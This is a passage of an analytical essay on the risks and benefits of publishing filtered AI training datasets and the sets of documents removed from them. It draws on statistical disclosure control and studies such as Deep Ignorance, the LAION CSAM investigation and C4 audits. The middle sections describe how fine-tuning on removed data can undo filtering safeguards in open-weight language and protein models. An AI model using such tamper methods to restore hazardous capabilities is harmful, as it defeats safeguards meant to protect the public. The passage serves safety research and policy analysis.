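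Their solution is to add a few counterfeit records. They put a made-up patient with bronchitis in Bob's group in the second release, so the group lists the same two illnesses as before. The general rule, m-invariance, requires every group to contain at least *m* records, all with different illnesses. It also requires the set of illnesses in a patient's group to stay the same in every release that includes the patient. The chance of guessing a patient's illness correctly is then at most 1 in *m*.

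Xiao and Tao tested this on records of American adults, with occupation as the secret. Under an older rule that checked each release separately, comparing releases revealed the occupations of nearly 100,000 people at the weakest setting. With m-invariance at *m* = 10, releases of 200,000 records never needed more than ten counterfeit records.

This method wouldn't hide what a safety filter removed. Xiao and Tao assume the intruder already knows whose records are in each release, and they protect only each person's illness, whereas the publisher of a filtered dataset needs to hide which documents were deleted. A counterfeit can replace a missing case of bronchitis because any case will do, but it can't replace document 3 from the velthane example, because anyone with the original dataset can search for that exact document and find it missing. Hiding its absence would require putting it back,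 which would defeat the purpose of filtering.

### Releases that are safe only separately

Organisations can also unknowingly undo each other's protection. *Composition Attacks and Auxiliary Information in Data Privacy* (2008) describes an intersection attack on separately anonymised releases that cover some of the same people. For each person, the intruder lists the possible values in each release and keeps only those that appear in all of them.

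Suppose two hospitals treat a woman for the same illness, and both publish anonymised records. At the first, the records that could be hers list asthma, diabetes and flu. At the second, they list diabetes, migraine and ulcers. Each release leaves three possibilities, but together they leave only diabetes. Neither hospital could have found this problem by checking only its own release.

Filtered datasets can combine in a similar way. For example, two developers might each filter the same collection of 10,000 documents, ten of them harmful. Each runs a safety filter that removes all ten and a quality filter that removes 999 harmless but badly written documents. About one in a hundred of the documents missing from each release is harmful. If the two quality filters choose independently, only about 100 harmless documents are missing from both releases, along with the ten harmful ones, so about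 one in eleven is harmful. After a third release of the same kind, the proportion would be about half. Real quality filters tend to agree on what is bad, so the proportion would rise more slowly. Still, how well quality filtering obscures what a safety filter removed depends on whether other developers publish their own filtered versions.

Abowd and Hawes (2023), in *21st Century Statistical Disclosure Limitation*, criticise statistical agencies, including their own employer, the US Census Bureau, for a habit they call "release and forget". Agencies protected each table or set of records once, before publishing it, although every further release from the same answers adds some risk. To test the consequences, the bureau's staff used only published tables from its 2010 census to reconstruct the individual records behind them. The reconstruction was perfect for over 65% of census blocks. The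 bureau's own rules at the time would have barred it from releasing those records.

Abowd and Hawes favour methods that measure how much each release adds to the total risk, above all differential privacy, which adds random noise to published figures.

### What the protection method gives away

An intruder who knows how an agency protects its figures can sometimes use that knowledge to undo the protection. A common rule for business statistics is that nobody should be able to estimate a firm's figure to within *p* percent. If only one firm contributes to a figure, the agency chooses which cells to leave blank so that the range of possible values for that figure extends at least *p* percent below and above the true value.

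Suppose a reader can work out only that a firm's sales lie between 80 and 120. If the reader also knows that *p* is 20, they can find the exact figure. The bottom of the range can be no more than 80% of the true figure, so sales must be at least 100. The top must be at least 120% of the true figure, so sales can be no more than 100 and must therefore be exactly 100.

The Government Analysis Function therefore tells officials to keep such settings confidential, but to tell readers what kind of protection they used and roughly how much it changed the data. Cox points out that a patient reader can still estimate *p* from the published tables of a large census with many single-firm figures.

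Knowing the general method can be enough for an attacker, even without its settings. *Minimality Attack in Privacy Preserving Data Publishing* (Wong, Fu and colleagues, 2007) gives an example with seven patients, two of whom have HIV. Andre and Kim share one combination of birth date, postcode and sex, and the other five patients share another. The publisher's rule is that no more than half of any group may have HIV, and it merges a group with another only when the group breaks this rule.

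The publisher releases a single merged group of seven patients, two of whom have HIV. Based on the release alone, each patient has a two in seven chance of having HIV. An intruder who knows the rule can learn more by working out why the publisher merged the groups. The group of five can't have been the reason, since at most two of its five patients could have HIV. So the group of two must have broken the rule, which could happen only if Andre and Kim both have HIV.

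Cormode, Li and colleagues (2010), in *Minimizing minimality and maximizing utility*, blame such leaks on trying too hard to preserve information. Wong and colleagues' remedy begins by grouping patients without looking at who is ill, so that the grouping itself reveals nothing about who is.

Safety filters have the same weakness. A careful developer removes a document only if the filter flags it, because unnecessary removals waste good data. An outsider who knows this can infer that a missing document was flagged. Excluding a whole category, as *MixtureVitae* does with biographies, avoids the problem.

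### How the two problems correspond

| SDC concept | In official statistics | In a filtered dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Protected fact | A person's illness, or a firm's sales | An item's removal label |
| Intruder | A journalist, a neighbour or a rival firm | Someone seeking weapons information or illegal images, a stalker, or a curious user |
| Earlier release | Another table from the same answers | The original dataset, older filtered versions, and any published scores or filters |
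| Suppression | Leaving a figure blank | Removing the item |
| Secondary suppression | Withholding harmless figures too | Removing harmless items too, as decoys |
| Threshold | The fewest people a figure may describe | The fewest items by which two releases may differ |

A blank in a statistical table shows that a figure is sensitive, but readers can't work out the figure if the agency has suppressed it properly. When a publisher removes a document from a dataset whose original is public, however, readers can still see the document in the original, and the removal shows them which document to look for.

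Requiring a minimum number of removals between versions also gives little protection if the filter is precise. Even if a publisher waits until there are 1,000 documents to remove, nearly all of them will be harmful, so the removal label will be almost as reliable for each as it would have been for a single document. Agencies recognise the same problem in tables, where a row of people who all have the same illness reveals each person's illness, however many people are in the row. A removed document's protection depends much more on the proportion of harmless documents removed with it than on the total number removed.

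### Where the comparison breaks down

An agency protects information that only it and the respondent have. Nobody outside the hospital can look up Bob's diagnosis. The instructions for velthane are already public, so an outsider learns only that they were labeled for removal. The label can still matter. The Government Analysis Function warns that public information may still carry risk once an agency puts it in a table, because the table can make the information easier to find or connect to a person.

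Agencies often aim only to leave an intruder in doubt, because an intruder who suspects that Bob has dyspepsia usually has no way to check. If *m* is 10, the intruder has at most a one-in-ten chance of guessing right, and most patients would probably accept that. Doubt only slows down someone who obtains removed documents, because they can read each one to check whether it is harmful. If one removed document in ten is harmful, they need to open only about ten to find one. Doubt gives more protection when checking is difficult, for example when only a trained chemist could tell whether a set of instructions would work.

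Statistical agencies worry about counts of one or two because, for them, exposing even one person is a failure. With hazardous text, the collection matters more than any one page, so a large removed set may be more useful to an attacker than a small one. Personal information is an exception, and the agencies' concern with single records applies to it almost unchanged. The stalker in the velthane example needs only the forum post with the woman's address.

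Finally, an agency owes confidentiality to everyone who answered its questions, whereas nobody needs to protect harmless documents like the bus timetable or the lentil soup recipe. The publisher of a filtered dataset can keep these documents, remove them or swap them for other harmless ones without wronging anyone, although removing or swapping them loses users some good data. An agency has much less freedom, because altering a harmless figure makes its statistics less accurate and some readers may need that figure.

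### Which rules carry over

Agencies begin by deciding whom they are protecting the data from. The Government Analysis Function distinguishes motivated intruders, such as journalists looking for a story, from people who happen to recognise a friend in the data. Before releasing individual records, an agency may ask volunteers to try to identify people in them within a set time, using the internet. A dataset publisher could similarly give trusted testers the filtered version and the public original and see what they find. The test would be more useful if it also measured how long testers needed without the filtered version, since the removed content is still in the public original. It wouldn't suit illegal images, which volunteers must not look for.

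The advice to use consistent categories also applies to filtered datasets. An outsider can compare versions filtered at different levels of strictness, just as they can compare the tables with age bands of 0 to 4 and 0 to 5, so a publisher should choose one level and keep to it.

Statistical agencies' practice of keeping their settings secret is only partly useful for filtered datasets. Withholding the trained classifier and its cut-off helps when the filtered dataset is private, but adds little protection when the original and filtered versions are both public. Secrecy also has a bigger drawback here than in official statistics, because researchers can use a table without knowing *p*, but can't easily tell whether a filter removes the wrong things without knowing how it works.

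The most important rule is to judge each release together with everything already published. The Government Analysis Function recommends keeping a log of past releases and checking every new one against it, including repeated releases that change only slightly. It also tells officials to consider data that other organisations have made public. A dataset publisher's log would need to cover the original dataset, earlier versions, scores, code and models, as well as other developers' filtered copies of the same crawl. Suppose a team withholds its filtered dataset and later considers sharing its trained classifier. The classifier contains no documents and might pass if reviewed alone, but if the original dataset is public, anyone could run the classifier on it and recover nearly all the labels the team had decided to protect.

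## How much does the removed set help someone who wants harmful material?

Nearly everything in a removed set was already public, so anyone who recovers it could have found the same documents some other way. The fair measure of a release is its marginal risk, meaning the harm it adds beyond what people could already do. Suppose a would-be poisoner needs an afternoon to find the instructions for velthane on the web, but only an hour with the removed set. The release saves that person a few hours. It does more harm if it also helps poisoners who would have given up during the longer search.

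Someone who wants harmful material can already search the web, ask an AI model or run a classifier over the original dataset. The removed set adds risk only where it works better than all three.

### How concentrated the harmful material is

Let p be the share of harmful items in the original dataset, r the filter's recall, and q the share of harmless items that the filter removes by mistake. The harmful items it removes amount to pr of the original, and the harmless ones to (1 − p)q, so

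precision = pr / (pr + (1 − p)q)

In a hypothetical collection of 100 million documents where p is 0.1%, r is 95% and q is 0.5%, the filter removes 95,000 of the 100,000 harmful documents and 499,500 of the 99.9 million harmless ones. The removed set therefore has 594,500 documents, of which 16% are harmful (its precision). Harmful documents are about 160 times as common there as in the original, a ratio known as enrichment. Someone reading one document a minute in random order would need about an hour to find ten harmful ones in the removed set, compared with about four weeks of full-time work in the original.

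Most of the removed set is harmless even though the filter errs on only one harmless document in 200, because the collection has 999 harmless documents for every harmful one. The result depends heavily on q:

| Harmless documents removed by mistake (q) | Size of removed set | Precision | Enrichment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 144,950 | 66% | 655 |
| 0.5% | 594,500 | 16% | 160 |
| 8% | 8,087,000 | 1.2% | 12 |

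Recall matters less. If the filter missed half the harmful documents and q stayed at 0.5%, precision would still be 9%.

The same formula gives an upper limit for real filters. Its denominator, pr + (1 − p)q, is the share of the original dataset that the filter removes. Dividing precision by p therefore gives

enrichment = r / share removed

A filter can catch at most all of the harmful items in a dataset, so if it removes a tenth of the data, harmful items can be at most ten times as common in the removed set as in the full dataset. The word list in *Deep Ignorance* flagged 8.42% of the documents for the main phase of training, which makes the limit about 12 times. If, for illustration, one document in 1,000 were truly hazardous, hazardous documents would make up at most about 1.2% of that removed set.

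O'Brien and colleagues think their filters probably have high false-positive rates, even with the classifier. Their randomly chosen examples include a Wikipedia article about a college basketball tournament that the pandemic cut short and a programmer's question about making software harder to reverse-engineer. Anthropic's classifier seems to have been more precise. When Chen and colleagues read samples of the text it flagged, they found the weapons-related material they wanted to remove.

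Precision counts whole documents, so it can overstate how much dangerous text a removed set contains. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* points out that unwanted passages often appear in otherwise harmless documents.

### Searching the web

The removed set is much less of an advantage than an enrichment of 160 suggests. That figure is relative to reading documents at random, and most people looking for dangerous material use a search engine instead.

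Suppose 20,000 documents in the invented collection mention velthane, and 200 of them explain how to make it. A keyword search of the original then returns one set of instructions for every 100 documents. The filter removes 190 of the 200. It is also more likely to remove harmless documents about velthane than harmless documents on other subjects, because they look more like instructions for making it. If it removes 10% of the 19,800 harmless documents about velthane, the same search of the removed set returns 2,170 documents, including the 190 sets of instructions. That is about one in eleven, so the enrichment is about 9.

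Error rates can rise this much among related documents. O'Brien and colleagues tested their word list on documents with a lot of ordinary biology. Judging by its recall and precision, the list flagged roughly 69% of the harmless documents in that test, compared with about 8% of all documents in the web data.

Removal labels probably help novices more than experts. A chemist can search for velthane and its ingredients by their technical names, which a novice may not know, but the labels can lead a reader to relevant pages without those names. They can also point to pages that search engines no longer list.

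### Asking a model

A capable AI model may be a better source than either, because it can explain a difficult step or answer a follow-up question, which documents can't do. Developers were already worried about this in 2025, when Anthropic said it "could not rule out" that its model Claude Opus 4 could significantly help people with basic scientific training obtain or make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons (quoted in O'Brien et al.). Models have improved a great deal since then.

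Refusal training offers little protection if a model's weights are public. So if an open model has already learned how to make velthane, the removed set adds little for someone who can run that model, especially when five in six of the removed documents are harmless.

The removed set becomes more useful if developers of open models filter their training data, because the models may then lack the knowledge in the documents. O'Brien and colleagues tested whether supplying the text would make up for the missing knowledge. They had a language model write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of biology papers, then asked each question with and without the abstract. The filtered models did well when they were given the abstract.

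Adding circuit breaking, a safeguard that scrambles a model's internal processing when a dangerous subject comes up, largely prevented this. But no combination of defences worked when the team both fine-tuned a model and gave it the text.

A removed set could serve as the library for such a model. However, O'Brien and colleagues observe that when a model finds dangerous information through a search tool, a person could usually have used the same tool directly. Similarly, the removed set gives the model little extra if an ordinary search would find the same passages.

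### Sorting the original again

An outsider could also recreate the removal labels by building a filter, and the computing is fairly cheap. O'Brien and colleagues' filtering run for *Deep Ignorance* used 2,880 hours of processor time on Nvidia H100 chips. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, price an hour on one of these chips at $4, so the run would cost about $11,500. For comparison, O'Brien and colleagues trained all their models under a computing contract worth $476,000.

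Someone who wants only some of the harmful documents can filter a small sample. A random 1% of the invented collection would still contain about 1,000 of them, and filtering it would take about a hundredth of the computing needed to filter everything, so access to the full removed set would save this person very little computing.

Good labelled examples are harder to get. The *Deep Ignorance* team built its word list and classifier from scientific papers that experts had selected for WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge. *Deep Ignorance* reports that WMDP's makers spent over $200,000 on its datasets and evaluations. An outsider who has the same papers avoids most of that expense, but without them would have to find experts or accept worse labels.

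Chen and colleagues had no labelled documents, so they used language models to write harmful and harmless examples. Their best classifier on these examples was a large general-purpose model with written instructions, which scored 0.96 out of 1 on a measure that combines precision and recall. They then used it to double-check a smaller classifier's decisions on real training data. The model they trained on the filtered data did slightly better on the weapons test than one trained on unfiltered data.

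An outsider could easily make the same kind of mistake without noticing, since few people can train a pair of models to check a filter. Labels from a developer who has run that test are therefore more useful than labels from an untested classifier, even if both classifiers appear equally accurate.

### Labels that are hard to recreate

Some removal labels contain knowledge that an outsider can't reproduce with computing time. Suppose the web has fifty recipes for a poison and only five work. Most readers can't tell which, and testing them is dangerous. If a filter removes all fifty, a poisoner learns almost nothing new from the labels. But if a team of chemists tunes the filter to remove only the working recipes, so as to keep as much harmless text as possible, the labels reveal the chemists' judgement about which five work, even though every recipe was already public.

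Expert labels improve a filter by helping it remove fewer harmless documents. But they also make the removed set more dangerous, because someone looking for harmful material has fewer harmless documents to sort through.

The removed set helps even more when the filter uses a hash list of illegal images. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to remove child sexual abuse images from the internet, licenses its list to member organisations and doesn't publish it. If a developer filters a dataset with such a list and releases the result next to the original, anyone can compare the two to find the images that matched. Outsiders couldn't identify those images themselves at any reasonable price, and nearly all the matches would be correct.

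Revealing what was removed helps an attacker most when the labels are both precise and hard to recreate. C4's labels are neither, because they come from a public word list that ignores context. If anyone could rebuild a precise classifier in a week from public examples, releasing its labels would save an attacker only that week. Labels that took great expertise to make but cover millions of harmless documents would also help less, though an attacker could combine them with a second filter.

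### Using the removed set as training data

Besides reading the removed documents, an outsider could use them to train a filtered model on what its developer left out.

*Deep Ignorance* shows why an attacker might need the removed set. O'Brien and colleagues tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning their filtered models on two passes through WMDP's 24,453 papers on biothreat-related biology. The models resisted this attack for up to 10,000 steps, whereas safeguards added after training generally failed within several hundred.

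Fine-tuning the filtered models on Wikipedia articles instead didn't improve their scores on the biothreat test, so an attacker needs a lot of text on the right subject.

In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) question how much missing information explains filtered models' resistance to tampering. In their experiments, the filtered models' advantage could disappear or even reverse for reasons unrelated to the information in their training data.

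O'Brien and colleagues don't regard 10,000 steps as a large obstacle in itself, because anyone equipped to run 100 steps could probably run thousands more at little extra cost. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one of these fine-tuning runs would cost about $50 if the attacker already has suitable data. O'Brien and colleagues expect the data to be the main obstacle. Based on what WMDP cost, they suggest that a good fine-tuning dataset could require tens of thousands of dollars and a lot of expert help, and that a dangerous one might be even harder to assemble.

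A leaked removed set could eliminate much of that bottleneck. In the invented collection, it contains 95,000 harmful documents, nearly four times the number of WMDP papers, though mixed with about five harmless documents for each harmful one. Since computing is cheap, an attacker might train on all of it. This may not work as well as training on the curated papers did. O'Brien and colleagues didn't fine-tune on their own removed set, and they say it is poorly understood how the care put into curating such a dataset affects the damage it does.

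Better defences could make a large removed set more valuable to attackers. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered medical text out of a model's training data, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous subjects, and also actively suppressed medical knowledge during training. For a model with a billion parameters, an attacker needed more than 20 times as much medical text to undo this combined defence and match an unfiltered model as they needed to undo filtering alone. A few thousand well-chosen papers may not be enough against this kind of defence, so attackers would have more reason to look for a large collection that somebody else has already sorted.

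### Viruses left out of biology models

Some developers of biology models have already filtered public virus data out of their training data. These models learn from protein or gene sequences much as language models learn from text. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) describes two examples. The makers of ESM3, which generates proteins, excluded viral proteins. The makers of Evo 2, which models genomes, excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi. Both models did worse on tasks involving the missing viruses.

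Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025), in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, then fine-tuned Evo 2 on sequences from viruses that infect humans. According to Bloomfield and colleagues, the model got better at predicting unseen sequences of the same kind. The experiment couldn't show how much of the lost ability had returned, because there was no unfiltered Evo 2 for comparison.

Maiwald and colleagues trained protein models of up to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins in the training data. Filtering out the viral proteins hurt performance on them but barely changed performance on other proteins. Fine-tuning the filtered models on the removed proteins brought them back to the level of the unfiltered ones, and the computing cost less than $80 even for the largest model. The team withheld its models, its filtered and removed data, and its fine-tuning code.

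That estimate does not include finding the data, which Maiwald and colleagues think is reasonable because most of the data are public. Public databases also record which organism a sequence comes from, so an outsider who wants the viral proteins can look them up without subtracting one dataset from another. In this case the removal labels add almost no risk, and the safeguard is weak because the data are so easy to get. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* similarly concludes that when models are open and the data are public, excluding the data slows or deters attackers but does not stop them.

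An attacker may not need the exact items the developer removed. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* found that models can sometimes recover excluded knowledge quickly from related species in the same genus. Maiwald and colleagues saw less of this between more distant relatives. When they removed only some viral families, performance fell mostly on those families. Controlling access to data is more promising where models can't recover the missing knowledge from related material, and Bloomfield and colleagues focus on new, unusually informative pathogen data that aren't yet public.

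### Measuring the added risk of a release

Publishers seldom measure marginal risk before they release a dataset. *The Moltbook Files* (Brach, Beltoft and colleagues, 2026) did so for one possible effect of its data. The dataset contains 232,000 posts and 2.2 million comments from the first 12 days of Moltbook, a Reddit-like discussion site where AI agents write the posts, with personal information and spam removed. The team tested whether training on this text would make other models less truthful or more likely to behave harmfully.

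Brach and colleagues fine-tuned a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters on the posts in their dataset at three levels of intensity. They also fine-tuned it on an equal number of publicly available Reddit posts. At the highest level, the model's accuracy on a test of common misconceptions fell from 36.6% to 18.7% with their dataset and to 21.4% with the Reddit posts. At the lowest level, the Reddit posts lowered accuracy more, to 20.9% compared with 23.1%. When another AI model rated the answers for harmful tendencies, the Reddit posts did about as much damage as the dataset. The team concluded that their release carries "only a marginal increased risk" compared with existing social media data.

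The result is based on one base model, one test of truthfulness and one AI judge, as Brach and colleagues acknowledge. It also concerns the posts they kept, so it doesn't measure what someone might learn from those they removed. Still, a developer could use the same design for a removed set. They would train one copy of a filtered model on the removed set and another on the same amount of text gathered by a competent outsider in, say, a week. The difference between the two copies would be a direct estimate of what the leak adds. The developer could run this test privately before deciding what to publish, preferably on a harmless stand-in for the dangerous subject.

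### The other kinds of removed material

Most of the evidence so far concerns hazardous technical text. Publishing hateful or sexual text that a filter removed usually adds close to no risk, because the web already has so much of it. The removed text also isn't much use to someone who wants to make a filtered model abusive. O'Brien and colleagues examined models that another team had trained on data filtered for toxic content, and these didn't consistently resist fine-tuning attacks better than unfiltered models. They suspect this is because a model needs facts to give correct technical instructions but doesn't need precise knowledge to be abusive.

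How much a removed set of personal information helps an attacker depends on whether they are looking for a particular person. A stalker who knows a woman's name can search for it in the original dataset or on the web, so a removed set with millions of other people's details adds little. A fraudster who will target anyone gains more from a large collection of documents that contain bank details. But the fraudster could find many of these documents without the labels, because free software already detects phone numbers, card numbers and similar details. Brach and colleagues used one such program, Microsoft's Presidio, and added their own rules.

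Revealing deletion requests adds more risk, because no software can work out who has made one. Learning that a document was removed may also confirm to a stalker that the address in it is correct.

Publishers aren't free to weigh the benefits of sharing illegal images against the risks, as they are with other removed material. In most countries, a general wish to do research is not a defence to possessing or distributing child sexual abuse material. Laws on sharing only the web addresses of these images vary more.

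Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled in 2012 that posting a link to such a file can count as making it available to the public, which is an offence under section 184b of the German Criminal Code. In the United States, the highest military appeals court held in *United States v. Navrestad* (2008) that a soldier who sent someone a link to an online folder of illegal images had not "distributed" them under the federal definition. But federal law also makes it a crime to knowingly advertise or promote such images, so Americans can't assume sharing a link is legal.

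Both rulings concern people who deliberately pointed someone to illegal files. A publisher who releases a cleaned dataset lists only the addresses that remain, and neither ruling settles whether it could be an offence to let readers find the removed ones by comparing the cleaned list with the original. Extracting the removed addresses and passing them on is much closer to the conduct in the German case. Opening those addresses could itself be a crime, even for a researcher who only wants to measure the filter's precision.

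## What do outsiders lose if the filtered dataset stays private?

Keeping a filtered dataset private gives malicious people less to work with, but it also limits everyone else. Without the data, outsiders can't repeat the training exactly, look for harmful items the filter missed, find harmless ones it removed, or train their own models on it. They also have to take the developer's word that the filter worked as intended. However, some of this work doesn't need the filtered dataset.

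### Repeating the work and building on it

The Google team that designed C4 published scripts for recreating it, but running them cost thousands of dollars. Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, put copies online so that other researchers wouldn't have to pay this. Filtering with a classifier adds to the cost, by about $11,500 for a run like the one for *Deep Ignorance*.

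Outsiders can check some results without the filtered dataset. Anyone can download the *Deep Ignorance* models, attack them and see whether they resist as O'Brien and colleagues reported. Repeating the training exactly would take the dataset and far more computing power than most groups have, so keeping the data private probably stops few people from doing it. More groups could use the data to train small models or to test another defence on top of filtering.

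People who train on someone else's filtered dataset also inherit its mistakes. Google used C4 to train T5 and the Switch Transformer, two of the largest English language models of their time, so both models missed any text that C4's word list had wrongly removed. Someone with only the filtered dataset can't see what is missing from it.

### Finding harmful items that the filter missed

The best-known discovery of this kind concerns LAION-5B, LAION's collection of more than five billion links to images, which developers used to train the image generator Stable Diffusion. LAION had tried to filter out unwanted images when assembling it. In 2023 someone told the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group, that they had found worrying material in the collection and couldn't get anyone to act.

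David Thiel, the observatory's chief technologist, investigated the dataset and published the results in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (2023). The study found 3,226 suspected instances of CSAM, and outside experts confirmed 1,008 of them, according to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse*. LAION withdrew the dataset.

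The researchers never viewed the abuse images, according to the Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*. They relied mainly on PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service that checks images against a hash list. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection then confirmed matches where it could. About 30% of the links they checked were dead, so the dataset probably linked to more abuse images when developers first trained on it.

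In *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data* (Hendrix, 2023), Thiel says the study was possible only because the training data were open. Thiel suspects that other image generators have the same problem to varying degrees, but outsiders can't check those with private data.

The data may not have needed to be open to everyone. Hardly anyone may lawfully search for such images, and few people can use the tools and hash lists the study relied on. A developer could give access only to a child-safety organisation. LAION didn't do this, though Thiel thinks such an organisation could have helped it remove every known abuse image while it was assembling the dataset. But because the links were public, Stanford could check them without waiting for LAION to invite it.

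Publication also made the mistake harder to fix. Thiel at first hoped to find and delete the illegal links, but the dataset's version history would then have listed every deleted link.

Missed items are harder to find in text. In the previous section's invented collection of 100 million documents, the filter missed 5,000 harmful ones, or about one in 20,000 of those that remained. Someone reading one document a minute would need about eight weeks of full-time work to find a harmful one. Hash lists are little help because even a slight edit to a document prevents a match.

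An outsider could instead run a different classifier over the filtered dataset to look for harmful text that the filter missed. This should turn up plenty of candidates, because classifiers often disagree. Stranisci and Hardmeier compared two that developers have used to clean well-known datasets, and found that profanity-check flagged only 35.8% of the sentences that a FastText model flagged as harmful. Some of the candidates will be false alarms, so somebody still has to read them.

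Public data also let outsiders find problems unrelated to safety. Dodge and colleagues looked in C4 for answers to tests that researchers use to compare models. For five tests in which a model writes text, such as a summary, 2% to 25% of the reference answers were in C4, depending on the test. A model trained on C4 could score well by copying them.

### Finding harmless items that the filter removed

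C4 is also the best-documented case of a filter removing the wrong things. The evidence is old, since the pages come from an April 2019 crawl and many newer filters don't rely on a word list alone. But few later datasets have let outsiders examine the removed items so directly.

Dodge and colleagues found that the word list removed about 30 million of 395 million documents (8%), but 42 billion of 198 billion tokens (21%). The removed documents were therefore more than three times as long, on average, as those that stayed. A long page has more chances to contain a listed word, so the list disproportionately removed long articles and reports.

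To see what the removed documents were about, the team used a program to sort a random sample of 100,000 into 50 groups by vocabulary. Only 16 groups, containing 31% of the sample, were largely sexual. Other groups covered science, medicine, law and politics.

The list was more likely to remove pages that mentioned a sexual orientation than pages that mentioned a race or ethnicity. The team read a small sample of removed documents and found that 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual. The list therefore filtered most of these pages correctly, but it also removed discussions of same-sex marriage.

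The largest differences were between dialects. Dodge and colleagues used a program trained on 60 million tweets to guess which variety of English each document was in:

| Variety of English | Share of documents removed |
|---|---|
| African American | 42% |
| Hispanic-aligned | 32% |
| White-aligned | 6.2% |
| Other | 7.2% |

The exact figures are uncertain because a program trained on tweets may misclassify web pages. The word list also explains only part of why these dialects are rare in C4. After filtering, 0.07% of documents were in African American English. Without the word list, the share would still have been only about 0.11%. Most of the shortage must come from elsewhere, such as the crawl, C4's other filters or the program's errors.

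Dodge and colleagues recommended that developers stop using word lists to filter web data and that they document what they exclude as well as what they keep.

### Testing a filter without its maker's data

Stranisci and Hardmeier show how much outsiders can learn about filters without access to anyone's filtered dataset. They compared seven filters on five samples of about 103,000 English documents each from Common Crawl's August 2024 archive. To see whose mentions the filters removed, they searched the samples for people listed in Wikidata, a public database, and found about 128,000 mentions per sample.

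They sorted these people by gender and by whether they were Western or "post-colonial". The second category covers people from formerly colonised countries and minorities such as African Americans. The five filters that look for harmful language removed these shares of mentions:

| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4's word list | 2.3% | 1.6% | 4.2% | 3.0% |
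| Hate-speech word list | 0.4% | 0.6% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Perspective (classifier) | 0.11% | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% |
| FastText (classifier) | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.7% |
| profanity-check (classifier) | 0.21% | 0.22% | 0.89% | 0.52% |

With every filter, the group that lost the largest share of its mentions was a group of women, although with Perspective the gap is tiny. Part of the difference comes from the filters removing what they were meant to remove. Among the Western women whose mentions were removed, the most common occupation was pornographic actor, which was not among the most common in the sample as a whole. Stranisci and Hardmeier accept that removing such text isn't necessarily bad, but point out that it makes women scarcer in data that already mention far more men.

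The study counts only people well known enough to be in Wikidata, so it can't show how filters treat text by or about everyone else. Outsiders also can't repeat the test on a filter that its developer keeps private. In that case, publishing the filtered dataset or the removed set becomes the main way for them to learn about the filter's mistakes.

### What developers disclose now

Most developers publish neither the filtered dataset nor an account of how they filtered it. Stranisci and Hardmeier list ten models, including GPT-4, Claude and DeepSeek-V3, whose reports don't mention filtering for harm. Dolma is an exception. It is an open dataset, and its developers reported how their toxicity classifier treated different dialects of English.

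Beam, from November 2026, is a more recent example. Reflection AI describes its safety filtering in one paragraph. The company removed duplicates, sexual content and some kinds of personal data, and it plans to add "tailored proactive detection for individual harms". The paragraph doesn't mention weapons. It also gives no figures, so readers can't tell how much text the filters removed or how often they were wrong.

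Reflection AI is much more precise about its quality filtering than its safety filtering. Its rule-based quality filters removed 68.3% of the English web text left after deduplication, and a classifier then removed 55.0% of what remained. It also reports removal rates for web text about science and code, and how closely its quality classifier agreed with a larger model's judgements. Since it measures all this, it could presumably also count what its safety filters removed.

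The quality figures can't replace the missing ones. Stranisci and Hardmeier tested a quality filter that favours text resembling Wikipedia. It kept 85% of all sentences but more than 90% of the harmful ones, because harmful text can be well written.

Publishing the percentage of data removed for each kind of harmful content would carry hardly any risk, because a figure calculated over trillions of tokens doesn't identify any document. Publishing Beam's filtered dataset would be a much bigger step. Some of the web data came from outside suppliers, so Reflection AI may not be free to release it.

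Statistics leave outsiders relying on the developer's honesty and competence. To check a figure, outsiders need some of the underlying documents, though often not many. Suppose a developer reports that 16% of the documents its filter removed were harmful, as in the invented collection. If the report is accurate, an outsider who reads 400 of the removed documents, chosen at random, should find about 64 harmful ones. The percentage found in such a sample would usually be within four points of the true figure. Checking recall is much harder, because 400 random documents from the filtered dataset would almost certainly include none of the harmful ones that the filter missed.

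### Do safety filters help censors?

Openness also matters because a developer could use a filter to suppress information, for example by removing political history in the same way as text about weapons. Ball and Hackemann (2026) argue in *Position* that methods for making models safe also suit governments and companies that want to control what people learn.

Ball and Hackemann cite a 2024 Financial Times article about Chinese AI companies, which begin by filtering out "problematic" information and building lists of politically sensitive keywords. They add that censored data can also affect developers who don't want to censor. They report that even Western models give censored answers when users write in simplified Chinese, which they attribute to the Chinese government's influence over the available text. A filtered dataset that looks clean and comes with no account of what is missing could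 spread omissions in the same way.

Ball and Hackemann want safety research to continue, but they want developers to release their policies, methods and datasets, at least to independent auditors. One objection is that publishing a good filter also teaches censors how to build one. They would have little use for a weapons classifier as it stands, but they could reuse the code and train it on different examples.

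This added risk is probably small. Ball and Hackemann themselves say that companies that have to censor already filter their training data, and that training a large model on the result takes enormous resources. Publishing the removed set raises the concern even less, because the set doesn't include the filter. It would also do more to expose a developer who had quietly removed accounts of a massacre along with bomb recipes.

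Voluntary publication won't catch a determined censor, who can refuse to publish. For such cases, Ball and Hackemann want standard tests that detect suppressed information from a model's answers, without the provider's cooperation or access to the training data. However, a model may avoid a subject because of its later training or its operator's instructions, so the answers alone may not show whether the data filter was responsible.

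### A release decision with written reasons

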